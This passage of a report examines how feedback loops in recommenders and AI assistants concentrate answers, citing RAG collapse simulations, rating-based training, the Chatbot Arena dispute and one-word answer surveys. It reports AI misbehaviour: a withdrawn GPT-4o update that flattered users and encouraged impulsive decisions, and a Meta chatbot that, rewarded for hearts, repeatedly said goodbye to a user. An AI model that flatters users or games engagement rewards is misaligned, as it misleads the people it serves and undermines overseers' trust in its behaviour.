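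Park and colleagues also looked at which item in a user's history got the most weight from the model that recommends items directly. For 86% to 92% of users, it was an item the model itself had recommended earlier. When real choices replaced half of the accepted recommendations, the figure fell to between 45% and 65%. They see this as a sign that the model was reinforcing itself. But a model that gave most weight to recent items, whatever their source, would produce similar figures, because nearly all the recent items were recommendations in the first case and about half in the second.

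Real choices did help keep the recommendations accurate. On the film data, when the model learned only from accepted recommendations, the share of users' actual later choices that it recommended fell by up to 6% over the five rounds. That share rose by 24% when half the new data came from real choices.

### How attention can favour frequent items

A model can also exaggerate popularity even when it learns from perfectly accurate records. *LLM Biases* (Han, Hu and Zhang, 2026) analyses how this could happen in a recommender built on a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models. The recommender reads a user's past choices and generates a short code for the next item.

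To do so, it gives each event in the history a relevance score, raises e to the power of each score, and divides each result by their total. The resulting attention weights add up to 1. Suppose one film appears six times among 100 past events and another appears four times. If all the scores are equal, the films receive 6% and 4% of the attention, which matches their frequencies.

Training tends to widen the gap between the scores of common and rare items. Each training example adjusts the numbers that represent the correct item so that it scores higher in similar contexts. A common item is the correct answer more often, so its numbers change faster early in training. Because attention uses exponentials, a small difference in score then has a large effect. If the more common film's score ends up 0.4 higher, its advantage is multiplied by e^0.4, or about 1.5, and grows from 1.5:1 to about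 2.2:1. An urn with a reinforcement exponent of 2 would turn the same counts into almost the same ratio.

For two items that suit the current context equally well, and leaving out a small error term, Han and colleagues prove that the average ratio of attention is at least

(p₁/p₂) × e^(c(p₁ − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the items' frequencies. The number c grows with the length of training, the size of each adjustment and how well the items suit the context. With frequencies of 6% and 4%, a c of 20 gives the score difference of 0.4.

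The proof assumes that training examples are independent draws from a fixed source and that every item starts with the same representation. It covers a single attention component with a simplified training goal, where training changes only the numbers that represent items. Most importantly, Han and colleagues assume that later training doesn't erase the advantage frequent items gain early on. They cite experiments in which early advantages lasted, but have no general proof that this happens.

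The formula also doesn't favour every popular item. In this model, when each item's fit to a context is measured against the average and weighted by frequency, the values add up to zero, so some items must fit worse than average. For those items, c is negative and the formula doesn't guarantee amplification. Popularity helps an item most when the item is already relevant. The result covers only attention inside one component, and other parts of the network could strengthen or weaken the effect before the system recommends anything.

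Many of these recommenders also give similar items overlapping codes, so an obscure film whose code consists of common pieces can benefit from the popularity of other films. In urn terms, buying one film adds a fraction of a ball for films with similar codes, but nothing for an unusual film with a rare code.

All of this can happen in a single training run on fixed data, so by itself it is a static bias. Han and colleagues expect the bias to compound when exposure leads to more purchases and those purchases become training data, but the theorem doesn't cover that feedback loop.

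### What delegated choices add

Han and colleagues analyse retraining separately. In each round, some users choose for themselves and others delegate the choice to the assistant. The next model trains on both kinds of choice and reproduces their combined frequencies exactly. They measure concentration by the sum of squared shares and prove that it rises from round to round.

But the rise is small, because delegated choices copy the model's current frequencies and only chance variation in each sample adds to concentration. Suppose ten items are equally popular and each round has 100 independent choices and 900 delegated ones. The sum of squared shares starts at 0.100, rises to about 0.109 in the first trained model and levels off near 0.113.

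Even that small rise depends on the proof using the same sample of independent choices in every round, although Han and colleagues describe the choices as fresh each time. If the choices were fresh, concentration would fall after the first model and settle near 0.105, because new independent choices would average out the random variation in earlier ones.

Delegation matters much more if the model exaggerates frequencies, which the attention mechanism might cause. Suppose 55% of independent users prefer film A to film B, and the assistant chooses between them like an urn with an exponent of 2. If samples are large enough that chance has no effect, film A's long-run share depends on how many users delegate.

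| Choices delegated to the assistant | Long-run share of film A |
|---|---|
| None | 55% |
| 50% | 69% |
| 80% | 90%, or 13% after a bad start |

When users delegate half of their choices, the assistant exaggerates their preference in the same way every time. When they delegate 80%, lock-in becomes possible. Film A normally rises to 90%, but if chance pushes its share below about 48% early on, the less popular film takes over. If the assistant copied frequencies without exaggerating them, film A would settle at 55% in every row.

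How a shop displays its products could have a similar effect. Han and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Allouah and colleagues, which found that AI shopping agents can favour options in particular positions on the screen. If a shop puts its bestsellers in those positions, an agent can extend their lead without looking at sales figures. Ranked lists seem to have had the same effect on songs in Music Lab.

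### Assistants that retrieve their own answers

An assistant with web search can use new material without retraining. It finds pages about the question, reads them and writes an answer from them, a method called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. If someone publishes that answer as an article, the assistant may find the article the next time someone asks the question.

*RAG Collapse* (Druck and Smith, 2026) simulated this loop with 1,019 questions. Most were requests for comparisons, such as the best restaurants in San Francisco, and the rest were requests for advice, such as how to improve a personal brand. The simulation began with pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited in January 2026. In each round, a model wrote ten answers from the available pages, then turned one or more of those answers into articles for later rounds.

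The researchers tried three designs. In the most extreme, new articles replaced all the original pages after the first round. In a slower version, a new article replaced one page each round. In the most realistic version, the original pages stayed available, one new article joined them each round, and a search tool selected the most relevant passages. The researchers counted a comparison question as collapsed when all ten answers named exactly the same items, and an advice question as collapsed when the answers in every pair they checked were paraphrases of each other.

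| Design and model | Comparison questions collapsed, start and end | Advice questions collapsed, start and end |
|---|---|---|
| Replace all pages, GPT-5.2 Chat | 3%, 88% | 30%, 91% |
| Replace one page per round, GPT-5.2 Chat | 3%, 88% | 21%, 95% |
| Add one article and search, GPT-5.2 Chat | 2%, 77% | 32%, 75% |
| Add one article and search, GPT-5.2, more questions | 7%, 74% | 8%, 83% |

Overall, 1,216 of 1,528 simulations collapsed. Simulations with Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 also collapsed frequently under the slower replacement design. When the researchers added no new articles, the answers varied only as much as random sampling would predict.

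When Druck and Smith replaced one page with a model's article, 23% of comparison questions collapsed, compared with 29% when they replaced every page. The models cited their own articles 39% of the time, original pages that a detector classified as AI-written 9% of the time, and pages by people 7% of the time. This was partly because the models' articles answered the questions more directly. But among pages with top marks for directness, organisation and relevance, the models still cited their own 38% of the time and the others 13%. A model's own article is therefore equivalent to several balls in the urn.

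The models also exaggerated agreement among their sources. The share of answers that named an item was generally larger than the share of pages that mentioned it, and it levelled off once about five of the ten pages mentioned the item. This pattern pushes a fairly common item towards appearing in every answer.

Whether rarer items keep appearing depends more on luck. Suppose a certain streamer appears in half of the answers to "Who are the best Twitch streamers currently?" If the answer that becomes an article includes that streamer, later answers are likely to as well, but otherwise the streamer may soon disappear. In one run of this question, xQc went from appearing in half of the answers to all of them within five rounds, while Ninja, who had often appeared at first, dropped out.

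Druck and Smith ran this question nine times from the same starting pages, and different streamers survived each time. This small parallel-worlds test is better evidence of path dependence than the collapse rates are. Chance didn't determine everything, since only about 7% to 10% of the items that appeared in every answer at the start dropped out. The researchers ran the other questions only once because of the cost, so it isn't clear how often chance determines which items survive.

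Users in these simulations never express a preference. Publishing the model's answer adds a ball to the urn, whether or not anyone liked the answer. The loop can therefore make an assistant repetitive without making its answers more popular. Shared sources could also link the urns of different assistants. Druck and Smith cite a 2025 simulation by Tianyu Wang and colleagues in which different language models wrote to and read from one database and gradually became more alike.

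The simulations make collapse easier than it would be on the real web. The same question returns every round, the same model writes every new article, and nobody publishes anything else. In the two replacement designs, the model is certain to receive its own articles. The researchers ended many of the larger runs once the answers had stayed the same for four rounds, so they would have missed any later recovery. Druck and Smith work for Graphite, which has a tool that tracks prompts, and marketers most want to influence answers to comparison questions.

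The researchers do have some evidence from a deployed assistant, ChatGPT. A detector classified 38.9% of the pages it cited for their questions as wholly or partly AI-written in January 2026 and 42.7% in June, so ChatGPT does draw on AI-written text. But the researchers can't tell how many of those pages began as ChatGPT's own answers, and in their simulations AI-written pages from other sources had no extra influence after accounting for quality.

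A search service could try to break the loop by filtering out AI-written pages or near-duplicates. But the filter might miss an article that someone wrote by hand after asking an assistant for the best films, and the assistant would still be reading its own list when it retrieved the article.

### Popularity bias or popularity feedback?

The studies differ in how much of the loop they demonstrate.

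| Study | Bias before any feedback | Effect of the loop | Different favourites in separate runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlacchi and colleagues | Yes, three recommenders covered little of the Amazon catalogue | Concentration rose in simulated shopping | Not reported |
| Park and colleagues | Yes, in two of three designs | Popularity bias grew in simulation | Not reported |
| Han and colleagues | Yes, in theory, if early advantages last | A small rise in concentration, in theory | Not tested |
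| Druck and Smith | Yes, models preferred their own articles | Most simulated answers collapsed | Yes, for one question |

The evidence for static bias is stronger because it requires fewer assumptions about what people do next. In the simulations, the researchers decide how many users follow a recommendation or how soon an article reaches the search results. On real services, far fewer users might follow recommendations, articles might take much longer to reach the results, and independent choices could limit the feedback loop.

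A shop could measure both halves of the loop by having its assistant leave out a random selection of products for several months. If sales of those products fell compared with the rest, recommendations were raising popularity. The shop could then let the assistant recommend everything again and see whether it chose the left-out products less often than before. If their sales had fallen but it recommended them as often as before, the assistant would have a bias that affects sales but isn't reinforced by them.

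## How ratings and engagement reach the assistants people use

Companies train assistants on what users like, so some products have the kind of feedback loop that a Pólya urn requires. The loop's strength depends on how much users' ratings count in training, which few companies disclose.

### What companies may do with ratings

According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company trains on people's ChatGPT conversations unless they opt out. If someone who has opted out presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may still train on the whole conversation. It doesn't train on business customers' data by default.

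Anthropic uses consumer chats to improve its models if the user allows it. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, when someone rates an answer, the company stores the entire conversation for up to five years and may train on it.

As of August 2026, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* describes similar rules for Gemini. Google trains on people's chats if they leave the Keep Activity setting on. Human reviewers also read some chats, judge whether the answers were poor and suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve later answers. In urn terms, a reviewer who suggests a better answer adds a ball of a colour the model didn't draw.

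Microsoft's *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use* gives pooled thumbs-up and thumbs-down selections as an example of what its Copilot models can learn from. Users can opt out of this training.

These policies set out what companies may do. They don't show how often a rating changes a model, or by how much.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

The best-known case of ratings changing an assistant is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI began releasing it on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

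OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a fuller account on 2 May, it explained that the update had combined several changes, including new ways of using memory, fresher data and an extra reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked helpful on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that users' ratings probably made the problem worse because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

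A moderate change in the weight of a reward can greatly change how often a model gives a particular answer. Suppose the main reward scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, while users' ratings score the flattering answer 1.5 points higher. If ratings make up 20% of the total, the frank answer leads by 0.5 points (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1.5). If they make up half, the flattering answer leads by 0.25 points. Under the usual formula for preference training, with a penalty weight of 0.1, a model that started out equally likely to give either answer would give the frank one 99% of the time with ratings at 20% and 8% of the time with ratings at half. OpenAI hasn't published the real weights.

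Users' approval also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI ran an A/B test, which gives different versions to different groups of users and compares the results, and users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and followed the users' response. It has since added a sycophancy test. It also promised to block releases over problems with a model's personality even when A/B tests look good, and to give more weight to experts' hands-on testing.

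The episode shows that ratings can help change an assistant with 500 million weekly users in a single update. OpenAI altered several things at once, so the episode can't show how much of the change came from ratings. It isn't evidence of early luck either, because if people generally rate agreement highly, any copy of the model trained on the same kind of ratings would probably have moved in the same direction. OpenAI also withdrew the model when the feedback loop had barely begun a second round.

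OpenAI didn't report whether answers became less varied. Flattery could make answers more alike in tone but less alike in content, since an assistant might tell two people with opposite plans that each plan was excellent.

### Hearts and goodbyes

Researchers at Meta have published the figures missing from OpenAI's account. Users of the company's Meta AI chatbot can attach a heart to an answer, and about one message in a thousand gets one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million answers to predict the chance of a heart. They trained three versions of an assistant, each with a different weight on that prediction, and kept the weights for helpfulness and safety fixed at 0.7 and 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

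| Weight on hearts | Change in the rate of hearts | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

The largest increase was from about 100 hearts per 100,000 messages to 128. Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to get one. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

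If Meta had trained a model to copy only the messages that got hearts, one round would have raised the share of messages containing "bye" from 0.72% to about 1.4%. The strongest training had about the effect of two such rounds. But being common did not help "bye", because the reward was each message's predicted chance of getting a heart, not the total number of hearts. This is steady selection, so a parallel copy of the assistant would probably also have learned to say "bye" more often.

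### Fifteen generations of chat characters

Meta has also documented a loop that ran for many rounds. Its users can create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind these characters, which Meta developed to increase engagement. Meta deployed eight of them after the public launch in July 2024, and seven of those eight increased engagement in week-long A/B tests. The largest increases were 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4% in how much active users used them.

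Paid annotators supplied the main reward by comparing pairs of answers. The researchers found users' behaviour too noisy to use as the main reward. They used only two predictions about users to help choose training examples: whether a user would give a thumbs-up and whether they would continue the conversation.

Several of the researchers' rules stopped popularity from building up in the data. No character could supply more than 3% of the sampled conversations, so a character with 30% of the traffic counted no more than one with 3%. They also removed near-identical prompts, asked annotators to flag stock phrases, and tracked features such as emoji and the words "I feel like".

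Each version started from Meta's Llama 3.1 model rather than from the previous version, and trained on a mixture that included safety examples and Llama's own general training data. But recent versions wrote many of the candidate answers from which the researchers chose new examples, so a habit could pass from one version to the next through those examples.

With the twelfth version, a round of feedback moved the model too far. The reward model scored its answers higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time on conversations from real users, but only 43.7% of the time on internal test conversations. When Meta deployed it, use per active user fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues now aim for a rate of about 60% and treat anything above 65% as a warning, which limits how far one round of feedback can move the model.

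### Learning from what users accept

Cursor, a code editor, has a much faster loop. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit as they type, and they can accept the suggestion by pressing Tab. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report that the model handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version of the model and collect the data for the next round of training. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain say most other providers use fixed datasets or paid raters and release a new model every few months.

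In a simplified version of Cursor's reward, the model gets 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. The model therefore maximizes its average reward by showing only suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance.

The model trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted a 28% larger share of those they saw. Multiplying the two (0.79 × 1.28) gives 1.01, so the number of accepted suggestions per request hardly changed. Most of the improvement came from leaving out suggestions that people would have rejected.

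Chance has little effect in any one round because an hour and a half brings about 25 million requests. Suppose one request in a thousand involves a choice between two equally good ways to write a line, and the model uses each half the time. Chance would typically move the split among those 25,000 cases by about 0.3 percentage points. If each new version copied the latest split exactly, these shifts could add up to about 6 points over 400 rounds, or roughly a month. Jackson and colleagues don't report whether suggestions became more uniform.

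An earlier product, Chai Research's app for chatting with characters, used feedback to select answers without changing the chatbot's weights. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes a system in which the chatbot wrote four replies to each message and the user saw the one that a second model scored highest. The second model learned from users' behaviour, such as whether they continued the conversation or asked for a different reply. The best version made conversations up to 70% longer.

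| What the scoring model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Of the three signals, the one that lengthened conversations most was the worst at bringing people back. How a company chooses to measure popularity can therefore change which answers its users see.

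Selecting among candidate replies can concentrate answers even without retraining. If a chatbot writes a certain kind of reply 5% of the time and the scoring model always ranks it first, users see it 19% of the time when there are four candidates and 56% when there are sixteen. The share stays there unless the company retrains the chatbot or the scoring model on the results. Irvine and colleagues proposed retraining the two models in turn on the latest conversations, but had not yet done so.

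### Rival labs and the same voters

Competing labs can also learn from one shared set of users. On the website Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The site estimates each model's strength, assuming that a model of strength a beats one of strength b with probability a/(a + b), and ranks the models by strength. Because the models are unnamed, their popularity can't sway voters directly. The estimates also account for the strength of each model's opponents, so a model doesn't rise just by appearing often.

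Labs can still use the votes to decide which version of a model to release. The site's organisers told The Logic that early testing "helps model providers identify which variant our community likes best". Meta entered a version of Llama 4 that it had optimised for human preference. According to BetaKit, the organisers objected and changed their policy. If several labs choose versions that suit the same voters, their models could become more alike, as models trained on pooled feedback do, even if early chance events play no part.

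In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed two million votes on 243 models and argued that the site favoured large companies. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard. They found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4, and that labs could choose to publish only their best result. Models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's contests, compared with at most 3.3% for Reka, a smaller company. Each contest can give a lab one more user prompt to learn from.

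"The Leaderboard Illusion" estimates the value of Chatbot Arena data by comparing three versions of a small model, each trained with a different share of that data, with Llama 3.1 8B. The comparisons used ArenaHard, a test made of difficult prompts from the site. The version trained without Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons, the version with 30% Arena data won 42.7%, and the version with 70% won 49.9%. Scores on a general knowledge test fell slightly, so the gain was specific to Arena's kind of prompt.

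In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena's organisers said that any lab may test as many variants as the site has room for. They also pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses a language model as the judge, so it can't show how much a model would gain with human voters. Singh and colleagues had simulated gains of roughly 50 to 100 points from testing 10 to 20 variants and publishing the best, but the result depends on how much they assumed the variants differ. The organisers put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it disappears as new votes arrive. On the usual scale, 11 points would raise a model's chance of beating an equal opponent from 50% to about 52%, and 100 points would raise it to 64%.

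The organisers confirmed that they show the best models more often, to give visitors a better experience. This could create popularity feedback between companies, in which a high score brings more contests, more data and a better next model. The ArenaHard experiment makes it plausible that more data leads to a better model, but neither side measured the whole loop or checked whether rival models' answers became more alike.

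### What remains undisclosed

The table separates what companies and researchers have documented from what we can reasonably infer.

| Product | Documented | Inferred | Undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Ratings were part of the reward in a 2025 update | They contributed to the flattery | Their weight, then and now |
| Claude | Anthropic may train on rated conversations | Ratings affect some training | Whether they enter the reward |
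| Gemini | Reviewers' suggested answers help to improve the model | Users' feedback has some effect on later versions | How much it counts |
| Copilot | Microsoft's models can learn from pooled ratings | Widely shared tastes count most | How Microsoft combines the ratings |
| Meta's characters | Predicted user reactions help to select examples | Habits can pass between versions | How much the two user signals changed the answers |
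| Cursor Tab | Acceptances and rejections are part of the training reward | Luck mostly averages out within a round | Whether suggestions became more uniform |
| Chatbot Arena | Labs compare variants using votes | Shared voters make rival models more alike | How much each lab trains on the data |

The most important missing detail for the urn explanation is whether companies train on an answer's total likes or on how often it is liked when shown. Total likes favour answers that appeared often. Meta's heart model and Cursor's reward both depend on the chance of approval, which favours steady selection of well-liked answers over luck. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft haven't disclosed which measure they use.

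### How these loops differ from an urn

A Pólya urn has a fixed rule for adding balls, but people at these companies change the reward when they dislike the result. OpenAI said it would revise how it uses feedback to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, and Meta limited how much its characters could change in one round. Decisions like these can stop a habit that would otherwise keep growing.

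Users' ratings are also only one part of training. Even in Meta's strongest test, hearts made up 23% of the total weight (0.3 out of 1.3). The rest of the training can pull a model back towards answers that users' ratings alone would have displaced, as reference data does in a retraining loop.

Unlike an urn, which keeps every ball, an assistant loses much of the effect of earlier feedback on its weights when it moves to a new base model. But a company can keep the ratings after it replaces the model. Anthropic can store them for up to five years, long enough for about 32 releases at the eight-week interval between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. If a company reused old ratings each time, an early favourite could return in every new model. None of the four companies has disclosed how long it keeps using a rating in training.

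A rollback is like removing a whole batch of balls from the urn at once. OpenAI could do this within days because the flattery was obvious to anyone who used ChatGPT. A story opening that the model favours would be much harder to notice, because each user might see it only once. None of the launch checks that OpenAI described compares answers across users, so the opening could spread without giving the company a reason to withdraw the model.

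## Measured sameness across assistants and over time

Outsiders can't see how a company uses its ratings, but they can send the same prompt to many assistants and count the answers. Researchers have done this with creative requests, simple categories and factual topics. They found that rival assistants share many of their most common answers, but the evidence on whether the answers are becoming more alike is mixed.

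### One prompt, many assistants

Jiang and colleagues gathered about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot. They sent 100 of these requests to 25 models, 50 times each, and scored the answers for semantic similarity. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair of models.

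The lower averages are hard to interpret, because answers to the same prompt typically score 0.70 to 0.72 even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues still find a real effect beyond this, since the original study's answers to the same prompt scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs of answers with different ideas.

Counting ideas gives a clearer result than similarity scores. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and had a language model label what each answer compared time to. Of the 750 answers, 604 mentioned a river. At least ten models must have mentioned it more than half the time, because if only nine had, the total could be at most 600 (450 from those nine and 150 from the other six). Of the answers that Jiang and colleagues had collected from 43 open models, 90% mentioned a river.

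However, among the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, time was the one on which each model's answers were most alike. The river is also one of the oldest human metaphors for time, so people might choose it often too. The researchers collected some human answers to check, but didn't use them because they suspected that most came from language models.

*The One-Word Census*, by Tapan Parikh of Cornell Tech, avoids the difficulty of scoring free text by asking for one-word answers. Parikh gave 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree", to 105 models from more than twenty labs, repeating each prompt eight times. He counted two answers as the same only if the words matched after merging minor differences such as plurals. The version with 105 models dates from October 2026 and includes models released that autumn.

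Oak made up 95% of the trees named, hammer 95% of the tools and carrot 92% of the vegetables. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of the total. Answers varied far more in other categories, such as virtues, where the most common answer, honesty, made up only 23%. When the prompt was just "Pick a word", 46% of the answers were "serendipity".

The one-word limit doesn't seem to cause the agreement. Without it, oak was still the first tree named in 95% of replies. The limit did change some answers that were names. Models usually gave Picasso when asked for a painter in one word, but tended to start with Vincent van Gogh when there was no limit.

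Parikh also compared the models with American undergraduates surveyed in about 2004. Across 20 shared categories, the most common answer made up an average of 69% of the models' answers but only 36% of the students' first answers. Oak's share among the students was 31%. The comparison isn't exact, because the survey asked students to list as many examples as they could. A more varied group of people would probably have agreed even less.

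### Why separate urns would disagree

If each lab had its own urn, starting with a tenth of a ball for each of ten equally good trees, two answers from one lab's assistant would match 55% of the time in the long run, because most urns would develop a strong favourite. Two answers from different labs would match only 10% of the time, because each urn would develop its favourite independently, by chance. In the census, two answers drawn at random from all the models are both "oak" about 90% of the time (0.95 × 0.95).

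A single shared favourite would be weak evidence, because three separate urns with five equally good metaphors would have the same leader 4% of the time by chance. But the census found strong agreement in dozens of categories across more than twenty labs. The chance that twenty urns with ten equally good trees would all have the same leader is 1 in 10 billion billion. Urns that all started with extra balls for oak would have the same leader more often, but the starting balls would be the cause.

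The models' less common answers are also similar. When models named a condiment other than ketchup, they named mustard 91% of the time. When they named an inventor other than Edison, they named Tesla 95% of the time. Separate urns would produce different second choices as well as different first choices. The models instead behave as if they had learned much the same ranking of answers.

The second of the four tests for popularity feedback is whether parallel systems develop different favourites. Assistants from different labs clearly share their strongest favourites. This counts against early luck inside each lab as the source of those favourites, but feedback could still have strengthened a preference the labs already shared.

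Some models and model families also have distinctive habits, which suggests separate histories. Claude Fable 5 named gouda as its cheese all eight times, while most models said cheddar. Parikh found that models from the same family share particular rare answers more often than their overall rates of rare answers would predict. For 56 of 93 models, the most similar other model was from the same family, compared with about 43 expected. Separate urns at each lab could produce such habits, but so could training data that a lab uses for several models.

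### Common text, common tastes or copying

Common training text is the best-supported explanation for most of the one-word favourites. Before post-training, the open models that Parikh tested ranked the shared favourite first among the leading answers in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. This fits Fortier and colleagues' conclusion that fine-tuning amplifies favourites the pretrained model already has.

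Word frequency alone doesn't explain the models' favourite answers. "Potato" is more common in English than "carrot", but it made up only 4 of 828 vegetable answers. In only 14 of the 96 categories, the favourite was also the answer most common in English among those the models gave. Models may have learned which examples writers treat as typical of a category, and these aren't always the most common words.

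Common human taste explains these favourites less well. Models and people had the same top answer in only five of the 14 categories with full survey data. Orange made up 14% of people's first answers for a fruit, but only 3 of 828 answers from models. It also seems unlikely that many users have rated an assistant's choice of tree. If ratings did make oak more common, they probably did so indirectly, through training on other prompts.

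"Serendipity" looks more like copying. Parikh asked successive versions of OLMo 3.1, an open model, to pick a word about 200 times each.

| Version of OLMo 3.1 | Answers that were "serendipity" |
|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 14% |
| After preference training | 7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 2% |

The fine-tuning data contains examples in which a made-up tool returns a random word, most often "serendipity". A language model wrote those examples, so OLMo may have learned another model's habit. Parikh hasn't tested this by removing the examples and training again. The later stages of training made the word rarer, which is the opposite of what we would expect if raters' preferences had made it popular.

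If several labs train on similar automatic judges, their models could also converge on the same answer, even when people like other answers just as much. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of 750 answers, then compared the ratings with scores from reward models and from language models acting as judges. The scores matched people's ratings less well among answers that people liked about equally. This is weak evidence, though, because correlations usually fall when researchers look only at answers of similar quality.

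On broader questions, post-training seems to shift different model families in similar directions. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) compared pretrained and post-trained models from eight open families. They asked the models for the best solution to the climate crisis in 64 wordings, 50 times each, and sorted the answers into 48 topics.

Mentions of renewable energy increased most. The odds that an answer mentioned it were about 45 times higher for large post-trained models than for small pretrained ones. If a small pretrained model mentioned renewables in 10% of its answers, 45 times higher odds would mean 83%. Political and social change, alternative economic systems and nuclear power all became less common. In answers about poverty and homelessness, retraining workers and universal basic income became more common, while reforms of pensions and of how landlords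 operate became less common.

These shifts are averages across the eight families. Peter and colleagues used a statistical model that assumes post-training has the same effect in each family, so we can't tell from their estimates whether every family moved the same way. Some newer commercial models did differ, mentioning nuclear power much more often. The comparison also treats post-training as one step, so it can't separate the effect of raters' tastes from that of example answers. But if each family's favourites had arisen separately by chance, the shifts would tend to cancel out in the average.

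### Has sameness grown?

The first test for popularity feedback is whether concentration rises over time. The most encouraging evidence that it doesn't comes from *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025), a study led by researchers at the University of Copenhagen. They gave 27 models released between late 2022 and 2025 200 different prompts on each of 155 topics, such as nuclear weapons and K-pop. They then split the answers into about 70 million claims and grouped claims with the same meaning.

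Their measure of variety is the effective number of claims. A model that makes 1,000 different claims equally often scores 1,000, and it scores lower if it makes some of them much more often than others. Newer models scored higher than older ones in the Llama, Gemma and OpenAI families, but not in Alibaba's Qwen family. Gemma 3 and GPT-5 made the largest gains. Larger models tended to be less varied than smaller ones.

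Every model still scored below a web search. The first 40 Google results for each topic had an average score of 3,110, against 2,621 for GPT-5, the best model. Search was at least 18.7% more varied than GPT-5, so GPT-5 was about 16% less varied than search. (The University of Copenhagen's press release *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) wrongly gives the second figure as 18.7%.) Forty web pages usually have many authors, so they would be expected to contain more claims than one model does. Someone who reads only the first result might see less variety than someone who asks an assistant several questions.

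Giving a model search results raised its score by about 660 on average, from a base of about 940. Wright and colleagues warn that this benefit could disappear if AI-written pages come to dominate the results, as they did in Druck and Smith's simulations of assistants that retrieve their own answers.

Comparisons between companies suggest the opposite. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) tested 68 models from 12 providers, released between March 2023 and July 2026. They used Jiang and colleagues' 100 requests and a standard creativity test that asks for unusual uses of objects such as a shoe. They compared only models that different providers had released at about the same time, and measured distance as 1 minus semantic similarity.

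| Task | Average distance, earliest models | Average distance, latest models |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual uses for an object | About 0.50 | Below 0.40 |
| Open-ended requests | About 0.34 | Just above 0.32 |

The researchers repeated the analysis 1,000 times with one randomly chosen model per company in each period, so that companies with many models would not dominate the result. The trend was downward every time, but the change on ordinary requests was small. The larger drop on the creativity test could partly reflect format, because the researchers scored each model's whole list of uses as one text. Two lists with the same headings and length could look similar even if they contained different ideas.

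Both trends could be real. Suppose assistant A tells lighthouse stories 90% of the time and clockmaker stories the other 10%, and assistant B does the reverse. Two answers from the same assistant match 82% of the time, and answers from different assistants match 18% of the time. If both assistants move to an even split, both figures become 50%. Each assistant is then more varied, and the two are more alike. But the two studies used different tasks and models, so the changes they measured may also be unrelated.

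The one-word answers don't show a consistent trend either. Parikh scored each model, in bits, by how unusual its answers were compared with those of all the other models. Each extra bit means an answer is half as common.

| Company | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo, 2.06 | GPT-6.1 Sol, 1.24 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2.11 | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 1.20 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Haiku, 2.29 | Claude Opus 4.5, 1.00 |
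| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5, 1.00 | Claude Sonnet 5.5, 1.98 |

Answers became more conventional across releases of GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen. Claude's did too until its fifth generation, when several models moved away from the common answers. Across the six main companies, newer models were slightly more conventional on average, but the trend was not statistically significant when Parikh compared only models of similar size.

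If assistants' answers behave like an urn that is still settling, they should become more concentrated as feedback builds up. Instead, answers within models have become more varied on factual topics, and one-word answers have become more varied in some cases and less varied in others. Popularity feedback may still be present, but other changes in training have been large enough to hide or outweigh it.

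### Users' messages after new GPT versions

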